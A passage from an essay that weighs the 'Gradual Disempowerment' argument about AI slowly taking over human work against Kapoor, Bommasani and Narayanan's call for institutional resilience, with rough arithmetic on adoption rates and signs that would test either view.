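History gives them some support. American factories took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. Much of what governments and managers do is also open-ended, so people may be needed there for longer than in programming. But a program that can take over a whole job requires less reorganisation than a motor did.

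*Gradual Disempowerment* is compatible with a slow pace, as its title suggests. If AI took over 2 per cent of the remaining human work each year, it would have taken over half in about 34 years. At 10 per cent a year, this would take less than seven years. The slower rate gives more than one generation of voters time to respond, but work still moves from people to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform, and consider a society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Kulveit and colleagues also want regulation and international coordination. The two groups differ on whether institutions will stay responsive enough to carry out such reforms.

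Observers could look for signs of this before the outcome is settled. If voters could still raise pensions or block an unpopular project as wages supplied a shrinking share of their country's taxes, that would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If officials in such a country gradually stopped responding to the public without being ordered to, that would support it.
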